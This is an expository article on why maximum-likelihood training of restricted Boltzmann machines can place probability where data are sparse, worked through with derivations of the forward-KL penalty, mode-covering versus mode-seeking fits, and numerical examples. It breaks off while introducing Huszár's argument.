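# Why maximum-likelihood training of restricted Boltzmann machines can place probability where training data is sparse

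## What is a restricted Boltzmann machine, and what does maximum-likelihood training change in it?

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a neural network with two layers of on-off units that defines a probability distribution over its inputs. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's parameters to give the training examples, such as images of handwritten digits or the known members of a protein family, as much probability as possible. The trained network can score a new example or generate new samples. Many RBMs generate samples that resemble nothing in the training data, which means that the fitted distribution has placed probability where the data are sparse or absent.

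Smolensky (1986) introduced the restricted Boltzmann machine in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* under the name harmonium. It is a special case of the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski used statistical mechanics to derive the first learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines (Montúfar, 2018, *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*). In 2002, contrastive divergence, an approximate method that Geoffrey Hinton co-developed, provided a practical way to train the restricted version. In Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, the computer scientist Christian Igel says Hinton "basically revived the field".

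Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025), in *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, acknowledge that deep networks have since overtaken RBMs on many tasks, and attribute the continued use of RBMs to how easily scientists can inspect them. Biologists fit RBMs to neural recordings, protein families and immune-cell receptors, and infer structure from the weights. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Hardouin and colleagues (2025), in *Designing molecular RNA switches with Restricted Boltzmann machines*, used them to design RNA molecules that change shape when they bind a particular compound. In physics, Jang, Glass and Chern (2026), in *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines*, trained RBMs on the spin patterns of magnets with competing interactions. In *Distributed Quantum-Centric Supercomputing with Multi-Layered Generative Learning for Intermolecular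 Interactions* (2026), an RBM helps recover electron configurations from the output of quantum hardware.

### Energy and probability

An RBM has n visible units, v₁ to vₙ, which hold a data point, and m hidden units, h₁ to hₘ, which correspond to nothing in the data and exist to create dependencies among the visible ones. In the standard version every unit is 0 or 1. Each visible unit has a connection to each hidden unit, and no two units in the same layer have one, hence "restricted". Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, give the usual energy function, which attaches a number to every joint state of the two layers:

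E(v, h) = −Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ

The biases b and c make single units more or less likely to be on. A positive weight Wᵢⱼ lowers the energy of states in which visible unit i and hidden unit j are on together. Low energy means high probability:

Q(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h)) / Z

Here Q is the distribution the model defines, and the partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E(v, h)) over all 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ joint states. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

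Data points specify only the visible units, so the probability of a visible state is a sum over every hidden state that could accompany it. Because hidden units have no connections to one another, that sum of 2ᵐ terms factorises into a product of m simple ones, and the result is

Q(v) = exp(−F(v)) / Z, with F(v) = −Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ ln(1 + exp(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ))

F(v) is the free energy of a visible state v, obtained by summing over the hidden units. It is quick to compute, so comparing the probabilities of two states is easy. Computing their absolute probabilities requires Z, which is a sum over every state.

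A restricted Boltzmann machine with two visible units and one hidden unit can have two modes, meaning regions of high probability with lower probability between them. If both weights are w, both visible biases are −w/2 and the hidden bias is −w, then the states 00 and 11 each have an unnormalised probability of 1 + exp(−w), and 01 and 10 each have 2·exp(−w/2). For w = 4 these are 1.018 and 0.271, and Z is 2.578, so the model gives probability 0.395 to each of 00 and 11 and 0.105 to each of 01 and 10. The hidden unit switches between the two modes, and is almost always off at 00 and on at 11.

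### The log-likelihood and its gradient

Let P be the distribution that the data come from, and let P̂ be the record of the N training examples, which gives each example a share of 1/N and every other state zero. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training examples:

L = Σᵥ P̂(v) ln Q(v)

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence (forward KL) measures how far Q is from P̂, averaging over the data, and it contains L:

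KL(P̂||Q) = Σᵥ P̂(v) ln [P̂(v) / Q(v)]

= Σᵥ P̂(v) ln P̂(v) − L

The sum on the left of the last line does not depend on the model's parameters, so raising L lowers the forward KL by the same amount. In the small example, suppose half the training points are 00 and half are 11. Then L is ln 0.395, or −0.929, and its best possible value is −ln 2, or −0.693. The forward KL is the difference, 0.236 nats. Increasing w brings the KL closer to zero, but it stays above zero for any finite w. Montúfar notes that this can happen in general, because the best fit may lie at the edge of what the model can represent.

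Training climbs L by small steps along its gradient. Since ln Q(v) equals −F(v) − ln Z, the gradient has two parts, and for a weight they are

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩(data) − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩(model)

The angle brackets stand for averages. In the data average, or positive phase, the visible units take the values of the training examples and the hidden units follow their conditional distribution given those values. The model average, or negative phase, comes from differentiating ln Z and weights each state by its current probability under the model. The biases obey the same rule with vᵢ or hⱼ in place of the product. At w = 4 in the small example, the positive phase for each weight is 0.491 and the negative phase is 0.440. A gradient step therefore raises both weights and leaves the biases unchanged for now, which increases the probability of the two modes and decreases that of 01 and 10.

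Training changes only the biases and weights, which determine the energy of each state. The positive phase lowers the energy of states that resemble the data. The negative phase raises the energy of states that the model makes probable, and it is the only part of the gradient that responds to where the model has put its probability. Each parameter affects the energies of many states. In *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Díaz-Faloh and Mulet (2025) trained an RBM with 784 visible and 400 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. Its roughly 315,000 parameters determine the probabilities of 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits, so adjusting them to change the probability of one image also changes the probabilities of a vast number of others.

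### Estimating the negative phase by sampling

The positive phase takes little computation because it needs one pass through the training examples, but an exact negative phase needs the whole distribution. To check their method against exact values, Sekimoto and Yasuda used 10 visible units, which have only 1,024 states. For the digit model, summing out the visible layer analytically still leaves a sum over 2⁴⁰⁰ hidden states, or about 10¹²⁰ terms. Practitioners therefore average over samples drawn from the model.

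Gibbs sampling is the usual way to draw samples from Q, and it is fast because units in the same layer are not connected. Given the visible units, the hidden units are independent, and unit j is on with probability σ(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Given the hidden units, the visible units are also independent, with probabilities of the same form. Each step draws the whole hidden layer and then a whole new visible layer. If these steps are repeated long enough from any starting point, they produce states with the frequencies given by Q.

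The difficulty is running the chain long enough. The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs before its state is nearly independent of its starting point, and it can be very long when regions of high energy separate the modes. In the two-unit example with w = 4, the hidden switch flips about once every seven or eight steps. With w = 10, which fits the same data much better, it flips about once every 150 steps. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a more realistic case, in which an RBM with only five hidden units, few enough to compute the log-likelihood exactly, often stayed on a single digit for many samples in a row.

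Running the chain to equilibrium at every update would take too long, so the common training methods start it near where they expect the model's distribution to be and stop it early. Contrastive divergence with k steps (CD-k) starts each chain at a training example and runs k Gibbs steps, often between one and ten, because the data should look like typical samples from a well-trained model. Persistent contrastive divergence (PCD-k) also runs k steps but starts from the samples left over from the previous update, because one small update hardly changes the distribution. Both methods only estimate the true gradient. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) found in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that the mixing time grows during training, so a k that was adequate early on can become too small.

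### What "sparse" can mean

Maximum-likelihood training scores a model on the training examples, not on the distribution they came from. *Machine Learning Topological Order from Defect Partition Functions* (2026), a physics study, describes generative modelling as extrapolating from a finite dataset to a distribution that is in principle unknown. If KL(P̂||Q) reached zero, where P̂ is the distribution of the training examples and Q is the model's distribution, the model would reproduce only its training set. Generating new samples requires some probability outside that set, so assigning probability where there are no examples is not necessarily an error.

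**Missed states** are states that P allows but the sample happens not to contain. The magnets studied by Jang and colleagues show how numerous these can be, because P is known in that work. One of their targets is a chain of spins, each pointing up or down, in which all arrangements without three equal neighbours in a row are equally likely and all others have probability zero. The number of allowed arrangements grows as the golden ratio to the power of the chain's length, reaching about 10²¹ for 100 spins. Any training set misses practically all of them, and the model should still give them probability. Any probability it gives to forbidden arrangements is misplaced. The trained RBM closely matched the true correlations between spins, but an average over pairs of spins would not by itself reveal a small share of forbidden chains.

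Outside physics, the true distribution P is rarely known, so it takes experiments to check whether a model is right to place probability where training data is sparse. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues ran laboratory tests on 476 RNA sequences designed by their RBM. Of the high-scoring sequences that differed from every natural sequence in 20% to 40% of positions, about 30% changed shape as their natural counterparts do. The model was right to give these sequences probability, though they were missing from the training data. It presumably misplaced probability on some of the other 70%, and we could not have distinguished the two groups from the training data alone.

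**Gaps between modes** are regions between clusters of data where P itself puts almost no probability. An image that blends two digits and reads as neither would fall in such a gap. In the two-unit model, 01 and 10 lie between the modes at 00 and 11, but whether they are a gap depends on P. If the units represent two coins that always land the same way, all of the 0.21 probability that the model gives to 01 and 10 at w = 4 is misplaced. If P instead gives each of those states 5%, about half of the 0.21 matches P. Ten draws from this second P would include neither state about 35% of the time, and the training set would then look like one drawn from the coins.

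Regions far from all data resemble no cluster and no mixture of clusters. *Mode-Assisted Unsupervised Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Manukian, Pei and colleagues, 2020) describes peaks of model probability in such regions. These spurious modes of the model distribution Q match no mode of the data distribution P, and they can trap the Gibbs chain during training.

The training objective, the model's capacity, the amount of data and the sampler could each cause an RBM to place probability in gaps and far regions. Fisher, Smith and Walsh (2018), in *Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines*, argued that the likelihood penalises such probability too lightly. Capacity can be a limit because an RBM can approximate any distribution as closely as one likes with enough hidden units, but every actual RBM has a fixed number of them. Montúfar gives an example with three visible and two hidden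 units, where no choice of parameters concentrates the probability on 000, 011, 101 and 110 while keeping it low on the other four states. With a small sample, a state that is improbable under the true distribution can look the same as a probable state that the sample missed. Finally, if the Gibbs chains never reach a region during training, the estimated negative phase includes no samples from it and so does not raise its energy, however much probability the model has put there.

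## What does the log-likelihood charge for probability placed where there is no data?

The log-likelihood penalty for placing probability where there is no data depends only on the total share of probability misplaced. A model that misplaces half of its probability scores only 0.69 nats per example below the same model with the misplaced part removed and the rest renormalised.

### The penalty for a given share

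Let A be a region to which P gives no probability, such as all the images that show no digit, and let m be the share of probability that the model Q gives to A. Write Q₀ for the distribution that remains if we delete A from the model and rescale the rest to add up to one. Outside A, Q(v) equals (1 − m)·Q₀(v). Since P is zero inside A, only the states outside it enter the forward KL:

KL(P||Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln [P(v) / ((1 − m)·Q₀(v))]

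= −ln(1 − m) + KL(P||Q₀)

The last term is a divergence, so it cannot be negative, and the forward KL is at least −ln(1 − m). It equals this bound when Q₀ = P, that is, when Q = (1 − m)P + mR, where R can be any distribution that places all its probability in A.

Baumann, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling*, derive the same term, which they call support leakage, as one part of an exact breakdown of the forward KL. Their quantum circuits were small enough for them to list every valid state.

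The two-unit RBM at w = 4 gives a quick check. When the data are two matched coins, the model puts 0.210 of its probability on 01 and 10, which never occur, and −ln(0.790) is 0.236. This equals the full forward KL calculated earlier, because the model splits the rest of its probability evenly between 00 and 11, as the data distribution does.

| Share misplaced (m) | Loss per example (nats) | Loss over 60,000 examples (nats) |
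|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 6,322 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 41,589 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 138,155 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 276,310 |

Each tenfold cut in the share of probability that stays on the data adds 2.30 nats to the bound. Conversely, a forward KL of K nats limits m to at most 1 − exp(−K). The model therefore misplaces less than 10% of its probability at a KL of 0.1 nats, but it could misplace up to 63% at 1 nat and more than 99% at 5 nats.

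The log-likelihood penalty can be small even when a model places much of its probability where there is no data. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *Expressive Power and Approximation Errors of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used a target distribution that is uniform over binary strings with an even number of ones. A model that gives every binary string the same probability has learned nothing about this rule and places half its probability on strings with an odd number of ones. Its forward KL is only one bit (0.693 nats), regardless of string length. The small RBMs they trained on such strings with contrastive divergence often did no better.

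### When data are rare instead of absent

P seldom gives a plausible-looking region exactly zero. Suppose it gives A a small share p, and the model gives A a share m. The forward KL is then at least

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − m)]

with equality when the model has the right proportions within A and within the rest. Setting p to zero gives −ln(1 − m) again. When m is larger than p the first term is negative, because the model gains something on the few data points that do fall in A. A model with half of its probability in a region that holds 1% of the data loses at least 0.637 nats, compared with 0.693 if the region held none. If the region holds 10% of the data, the minimum loss is 0.368. In the two-unit example, if P gives 5% each to 01 and 10, the model at w = 4 loses only 0.043 nats, against 0.236 for the coins.

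How the model spreads its probability within A now matters too, but only slightly. Baumann et al. and Montúfar et al. both weight the error inside a region by its share of the data. If A holds 1% of the data, an error of 5 nats in the model's proportions within A adds only 0.05 nats to the total. If A holds no data, the weight is zero.

### How much, and not where

The bound does not depend on R, the distribution of the misplaced probability. A model of handwritten digits that misplaces 10% of its probability loses 0.105 nats whether that 10% covers blends of a 3 and an 8 or all goes to one meaningless picture that the model generates repeatedly. A person looking at samples would judge these two models very differently. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes the likelihood as measuring how much probability leaves the training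 data, not where it goes. The reverse KL, which averages over the model's own samples, would be infinite in both cases.

In an RBM the penalty sits in the partition function Z. The misplaced states are absent from the data, so their free energies do not appear in the data average, but they do add to Z. If Z₀ is the sum of exp(−F(v)) over the states outside A, then

ln Z = ln Z₀ − ln(1 − m)

and this extra amount reduces the log-probability of every example equally.

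Reporting an RBM's log-likelihood requires estimating ln Z, and the estimate can leave out the penalty for misplaced probability. Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, showed how to estimate ln Z efficiently with annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a series of intermediate distributions, from one that is easy to sample to the RBM itself. If no run reaches the misplaced region, the estimate of Z will be near Z₀, the part of Z from outside that region. An RBM with 99% of its probability in the misplaced region would then seem about 4.61 nats better than it is.

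### A model that generates noise 99% of the time

Aäron van den Oord and Joni Dambre used similar arithmetic in 2015 to explain why their deep Gaussian mixture model scored well but generated poor pictures. The model describes images as a blend of very many bell-shaped distributions. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Van den Oord reports in *Deep architectures for feature extraction and generative modeling* that the model reached at least 6,384 nats per test image, against 5,372 for NICE, a neural network built from invertible transformations, and 4,893 for a single Gaussian. Its samples still looked cloudy and lacked strong edges.

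The argument, which Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, made widely known, starts from a model G that fits the data as well as one likes and a model R that generates pure noise. Mix them so that the noise gets 99% of the weight:

Q(x) = 0.01·G(x) + 0.99·R(x) ≥ 0.01·G(x)

ln Q(x) ≥ ln G(x) − ln 100

A sample from Q is noise 99 times out of 100, yet Q's log-likelihood on any image is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below G's. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap is at most 0.0015 nats per value. The deep mixture's lead over the single Gaussian was 1,491 nats, more than 300 times the maximum gap of 4.61 nats. Log-likelihoods grow roughly in proportion to the number of values in an image, while ln 100 stays the same, so the gap is even smaller relative to the log-likelihood for larger images.

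The log-likelihood gaps between image models are so wide partly because they reflect fine detail that people do not see. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) describes a test that randomly changes pixel values by at most one step out of 256. This almost invisible change worsened the scores of likelihood-trained models enough to undermine, if not cancel, recent advances in the field. The penalty for generating noise is negligible compared with such differences.

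RBMs usually model binary data, on which the gaps between models are much narrower. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, consider 1 nat a large difference on binarized MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in black and white. The gap there between a leading model that ignored the arrangement of the pixels and one that used it was about 2 nats. A model that generated noise 99% of the time would lose 4.61 nats, more than twice that gap, so it could not pass for one of the best on this dataset. A model that misplaced half of its probability would lose 0.69 nats and might still pass for one of the best.

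### Good samples with a poor likelihood

Theis and colleagues also constructed the opposite case, a lookup table that stores enough training images and adds imperceptible noise to them. It generates convincing pictures, but its log-likelihood on unseen images is very poor. For an extreme version, they used k-means clustering to compute 10,000 representative images from MNIST and drew from these at random. This model gives every other image zero probability, so its true log-likelihood is minus infinity. Yet it scored 313 nats on the Parzen window estimate, then a common sample-based substitute for the likelihood, while genuine training images scored 243.

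Combining the two constructions gives a mixture of 1% good model and 99% lookup table. It generates realistic images almost every time and again loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues concluded that log-likelihood and the appearance of samples are "largely independent" when the data have many dimensions.

Wu and colleagues found similar mismatches in trained networks. They compared two generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. They could not tell by eye which network's digits were better, but the average log-likelihoods on test images were 329 and 627 nats. The higher-scoring network also generated 37 ones and a single two in 100 samples. If a model gives each type of digit at least a tenth of the probability it should have, the error lowers the average log-likelihood by at most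 ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A variational autoencoder of similar size, which is trained to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, scored 364 nats higher than the better adversarial network, so the uneven digit counts could explain almost none of the difference.

The constructed mixtures prove that a model can have a good likelihood and poor samples, but they do not show how often this happens in models trained in practice. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and others in which models with a higher likelihood were also better at fooling human observers, although the image patches were small and all the models had been fitted by maximum likelihood. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), which aims to improve the likelihood of models that generate images by gradually removing noise, still says that visual quality tracks log-likelihood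 "only imperfectly". *Generative Frontiers* (2026), on diffusion language models, also cites the 2015 argument, but adds that for larger models the likelihood is a useful guide to how well they will do after further training.

### Uses that do not involve sampling

The noise mixture is a bad generator, but it can be a good model for other purposes. Consider inpainting, which means filling in the missing part of an image, or classification, which means predicting its label. For a given image x, the mixture's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of G and R, and Theis and colleagues show that the weight on G is

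α = σ(ln G(x) − ln R(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function from the Gibbs sampling formula. If the good model gives a real image a log-probability 10 nats higher than the noise model does, α is already 0.996. For photographs the difference is far larger, and α is practically 1. The noise has almost no effect on the prediction, because the task starts from a real image that R finds very improbable.

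Misplaced probability also has no effect on how an RBM ranks existing examples. It raises ln Z, but that term cancels when one compares the scores of two protein sequences, so their ranking depends only on their free energies. A biologist who ranks natural sequences would therefore have no reason to notice that 90% of the model's probability lay on nonsense sequences, whereas one who used the model to design new sequences would find out quickly.

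### Does a small penalty mean a weak incentive?

The 99% mixture has a high likelihood, but it is far from the maximum. If training could adjust the mixing weight, expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting mixtures, would replace the 1% weight on the good model with the average of α over the training images. Since α is nearly 1 for all of them, a single update would remove almost all of the noise. Van den Oord and Dambre show that a model can score well despite poor samples, but not that maximising the likelihood leads to such a model.

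An RBM has no mixing weight, but its gradient also responds to misplaced probability. Raising the energy of every state in A by a small amount δ would lower the forward KL by m·δ. This reduction is close to its maximum of δ at m = 0.99, and a hundredth of that maximum at m = 0.01. The incentive is therefore strong while the model misplaces most of its probability and weakens as that share shrinks. In practice, no single parameter raises the energy of A alone.

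The penalty also adds up over the training set. At m = 0.1 it totals about 6,300 nats over 60,000 images, so the whole training set is exp(6,300) times as probable under the model with the misplaced part removed. Any statistical test comparing the two models would detect this difference, but the comparison requires the cleaned-up model. The log-likelihood of a single model is not enough to determine m, because the best achievable score depends on the entropy of P, which is unknown for images. For the chains of 100 spins in the study by Jang and colleagues, the best achievable score is known to be about −48 nats, so a shortfall could be measured directly.

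Comparing two models on different images would not reveal the misplaced probability either. Wu and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 6.5 nats in the average log-likelihood of their larger variational autoencoder over 1,000 test images, mostly because some images are harder to model than others. With 60,000 images the uncertainty would still be about 0.8 nats, roughly eight times the penalty for misplacing a tenth of the probability. Testing both models on the same images removes most of the variation caused by differences in difficulty.

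We also cannot use the training examples to distinguish misplaced probability from probability on valid states that the training set lacks. A table that gave equal probability to each of 60,000 stored digits would score −11.0 nats on those digits. A good model of binarized MNIST that Wu and colleagues evaluated scores −85.6 nats on unseen digits. Nearly all of the good model's probability must therefore lie on images outside any training set of that size.

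When a rule defines which states are valid, drawing samples is a much easier way to estimate m. In *"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization*, Raj, Mathur and Perdomo-Ortiz (2026) call the share of a model's samples that are valid its fidelity, which approaches 1 − m as the number of samples grows. One of their datasets consists of strings of up to 30 bits in which exactly half of the bits are on, so a sample can be checked by counting its on bits. At m = 0.1, fifty independent samples would include at least one invalid string with a probability above 99%. For an RBM, this works only if the Gibbs chain has run long enough for its samples to represent Q. Fidelity also doesn't measure how much of the data a model misses, so a model that generated only a handful of valid strings would have perfect fidelity and an infinite forward KL.

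Since the likelihood favours removing misplaced probability, a fully trained model keeps a large share of it only if removing it would lower the likelihood more by worsening the fit to the data. The log-likelihood is the sum of ln(1 − m), where m is the misplaced probability, and the average log-probability that Q₀, the model without its misplaced part, gives to the data. If a change in the weights moves half of the probability off the data but makes Q₀ fit the data 2 nats better, the log-likelihood rises by 1.3 nats, and training will make the change. When modelling the fine detail of the data adds tens or hundreds of nats, such a change can raise the log-likelihood even if nearly every sample is then wrong. A model with enough hidden units could achieve the better fit without the misplaced probability, but a small RBM may not be able to.

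## Why does a model with too little capacity fill the gaps between clusters of data?

A model with too little capacity cannot fit every cluster in its data accurately. Giving some of the data almost no probability lowers the likelihood far more than placing probability where there are no data, so the model with the highest likelihood spreads its probability over all the clusters and the space between them.

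### What each direction of the divergence penalises

Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, which averages over the data. Swapping P and Q gives the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own distribution:

KL(Q||P) = Σᵥ Q(v) ln [Q(v) / P(v)]

If a state is common in the data but very improbable under the model, its term in the forward KL, P(v) ln [P(v)/Q(v)], is large, and the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a region that contains data. In the reverse KL the same state has a weight of Q(v), which is close to zero, so it contributes little. If the model often generates a state that never occurs in the data, the reverse KL is infinite. In the forward KL that state has a weight of zero and matters only through the probability it takes away from the data, which is the −ln(1 − m)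 penalty derived above.

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, studied how to approximate a complicated distribution P with a simple one, Q. Minka called the reverse KL zero-forcing because Q must be zero wherever P is zero. The forward KL is inclusive, or zero-avoiding, because Q must be above zero wherever P is above zero. In Minka's terms, the reverse KL avoids false positives and the forward KL avoids false negatives.

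An RBM gives every state a positive probability, because exp(−F(v)) is always positive. Its forward KL is therefore always finite, while its reverse KL is infinite if P gives even one state a probability of zero. For the two-unit RBM and the coins that always match, the reverse KL is infinite at every finite w.

### One Gaussian fitted to two clusters

The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two clusters. Let P be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means at −5 and 5, and let Q be one Gaussian with mean μ and variance s². Q has only one peak, so no choice of μ and s can reproduce P. The average log-probability that Q gives to the data is

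L = −½ ln(2πs²) − E[(x − μ)²] / (2s²)

where E is the average over P. The first term is the cost of spreading out, and doubling s lowers it by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The second is the cost of being far from the data, and it grows with the square of the distance.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives μ equal to the mean of P and s² equal to its variance. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance for two equal clusters as the variance within a cluster plus a quarter of the squared distance between the means. Here that is 1 + 100/4 = 26, so the fitted Gaussian is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 5.1. With μ at 0, L is −13.9 for s = 1, −3.46 for s = 3, −3.05 at the optimum and −3.35 for s = 10. L falls far more when the curve is much too narrow than when it is much too wide.

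The fitted curve Q peaks exactly halfway between the clusters, where its density is 0.078, about 50,000 times that of P. About 30% of Q's samples fall within 2 units of this midpoint, where P has about 0.13% of its probability. Another 12% lie more than 8 units from the midpoint, on the outer side of one of the clusters. In total, 42% of the samples are more than three standard deviations from either cluster's mean, compared with 0.27% of the data.

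This fit has a forward KL of ½ ln 26 − ln 2, or about 0.94 nats, and a reverse KL of about 3.7 nats. The reverse KL is the average of ln [Q/P] over samples from Q, and ln [Q/P] is 10.9 at the midpoint.

If the clusters are 20 apart instead of 10, the variance of the best fit rises to 101, and about 71% of its samples lie more than three cluster standard deviations from both means. The forward KL rises only to 1.6 nats, while the reverse KL rises to 18.2. When the distance d between clusters is large, the forward KL is close to ln(d/4) and the reverse KL is roughly d²/20, so each doubling of d adds about 0.69 nats to the forward KL and roughly quadruples the reverse KL.

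### The fit that sits on one cluster

The single Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL is centered almost exactly on one of the two clusters, with a variance of about 1. Either cluster works, since the two are equal. The table compares this Gaussian with the maximum-likelihood fit.

| Distance between clusters | Model Q | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wide Gaussian, variance 26 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
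| 10 | Gaussian on one cluster, variance 1 | 24.3 | 0.69 |
| 20 | Wide Gaussian, variance 101 | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| 20 | Gaussian on one cluster, variance 1 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

Researchers call the first kind of fit mode-covering and the second mode-seeking. The mode-covering fit includes both clusters but also puts probability in the gap between them, while the mode-seeking fit generates only realistic samples but misses half of the data.

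The reverse KL of the one-cluster fit is ln 2 at any distance, because within its cluster Q is twice as dense as P. *CoDMD* (2026), which describes a method for speeding up video generators, gives the general rule. If P consists of components that do not overlap, and Q stays inside component j, which has weight πⱼ, then

KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||Pⱼ) − ln πⱼ

where Pⱼ is that component alone. The best choice is the component with the largest weight, and Minka makes the related point that this need not be the one with the tallest peak. A model that drew perfect fours and no other digit would have a reverse KL of only ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if all ten digits were equally common. This mirrors the −ln(1 − m) penalty in the forward KL. Each direction puts only a logarithmic price on the error that it tolerates.

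The forward and reverse KL also have different gradients. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives these for a model with a separate adjustable score for every state, where higher scores mean higher probability. In an RBM, the score of a state is −F(v). The forward KL's gradient with respect to a score is Q(v) − P(v). The reverse KL's gradient is Q(v) times the amount by which ln [Q(v)/P(v)] exceeds its average under Q. If the model almost never visits a cluster, Q(v) is close to zero there, and so is the reverse KL's gradient. Training on the reverse KL therefore does almost nothing to raise the probability of a missing cluster.

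According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), the forward KL has no explicit mechanism for suppressing probability where P is small. It does have the indirect one described earlier, an incentive proportional to the misplaced probability, and a model that could set every score separately would soon remove the probability from the gap. The single Gaussian has only two parameters, so lowering its density at the midpoint requires shifting the mean, which moves the curve away from half of the data, or changing the width, which lowers the average log-probability whether the curve gets wider or narrower.

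When the clusters are 10 apart, making the wide maximum-likelihood Gaussian a little narrower still lowers the reverse KL, so this fit is not quite the local maximum or saddle point that Wang and colleagues describe as typical. The reverse KL reaches a shallow local minimum of about 3.3 nats at a standard deviation of 4.2, with the Gaussian still centred on the gap. Training on the reverse KL in small steps from the maximum-likelihood fit could therefore get stuck there and leave the gap filled.

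### The same error with binary units

Minka also works through a binary case, in which two units always agree and are both 0 a quarter of the time and both 1 three quarters of the time. The approximating model treats the units as independent, which makes it equivalent to an RBM without hidden units. The forward-KL fit turns each unit on with probability 3/4, so the model gives these probabilities:

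| State | P | Forward-KL fit | Reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| 11 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1 |

The forward-KL fit puts 37.5% of its probability on states that never occur, and its forward KL is 0.56 nats. It also makes 11 nine times as probable as 00, when the true ratio is three. The reverse-KL fit always generates 11, and its reverse KL is ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. (Minka lets the approximation add up to less than one, so the corresponding entry there is 3/4.)

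The forward-KL fit reproduces the averages that the model can control. Each unit is on exactly as often as in the data, even though more than a third of the samples are impossible. An RBM with hidden units also matches these averages at the end of training, because the gradient vanishes when the positive and negative phases agree. But the phases need to agree only on the averages of vᵢ, hⱼ and vᵢhⱼ, so the model's individual samples may not look like data.

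The size of this error depends on the model's capacity. When 00 and 11 are equally common, the best model without hidden units gives every state a probability of 1/4, so it misplaces half of its probability on 01 and 10. The single hidden unit from the earlier example reduces the misplaced share to 21% at w = 4, and further as w grows.

### When the direction matters

Both divergences are zero when Q = P and positive otherwise. If a model can match P exactly and training reaches the optimum, minimising either divergence therefore gives Q = P. If Q could be a mixture of two Gaussians, for example, it would fit both clusters and leave the gap empty under either objective. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), on training small language models to imitate large ones, notes that sufficient capacity and exact optimisation rarely hold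 in practice. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, adds that P generally lies outside the set of distributions a model can represent, so maximum likelihood converges to the member of that set with the smallest forward KL.

The difference between forward and reverse KL shrinks as the fit improves. Minka concludes that the choice of divergence hardly matters if the model family fits well. In the two-unit RBM at w = 4, when P gives 5% probability each to 01 and 10, the forward KL is 0.043 nats and the reverse KL is 0.053 nats.

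Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, tested whether training on the reverse KL still drops clusters when the model has ample capacity. They used the reverse KL to train a neural network with five hidden layers of 400 units on data from seven Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, and the network reproduced all seven. To help the optimiser, they had to add noise to both the data and the model and gradually reduce it, so that distant clusters influenced the model early in training. Mode-seeking, like mode-covering, is therefore a consequence of limited capacity or imperfect optimisation.

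### Is likelihood the wrong objective for realistic samples?

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argued that nobody should use maximum likelihood to train a model whose only purpose is to generate realistic samples. Huszár considered a person who judges the plausibility of one sample at a time, and assumed that this person has learned the true distribution P accurately and finds a sample x less plausible the larger its surprisal, −ln P(x). The model should then minimise the average surprisal of its own samples.

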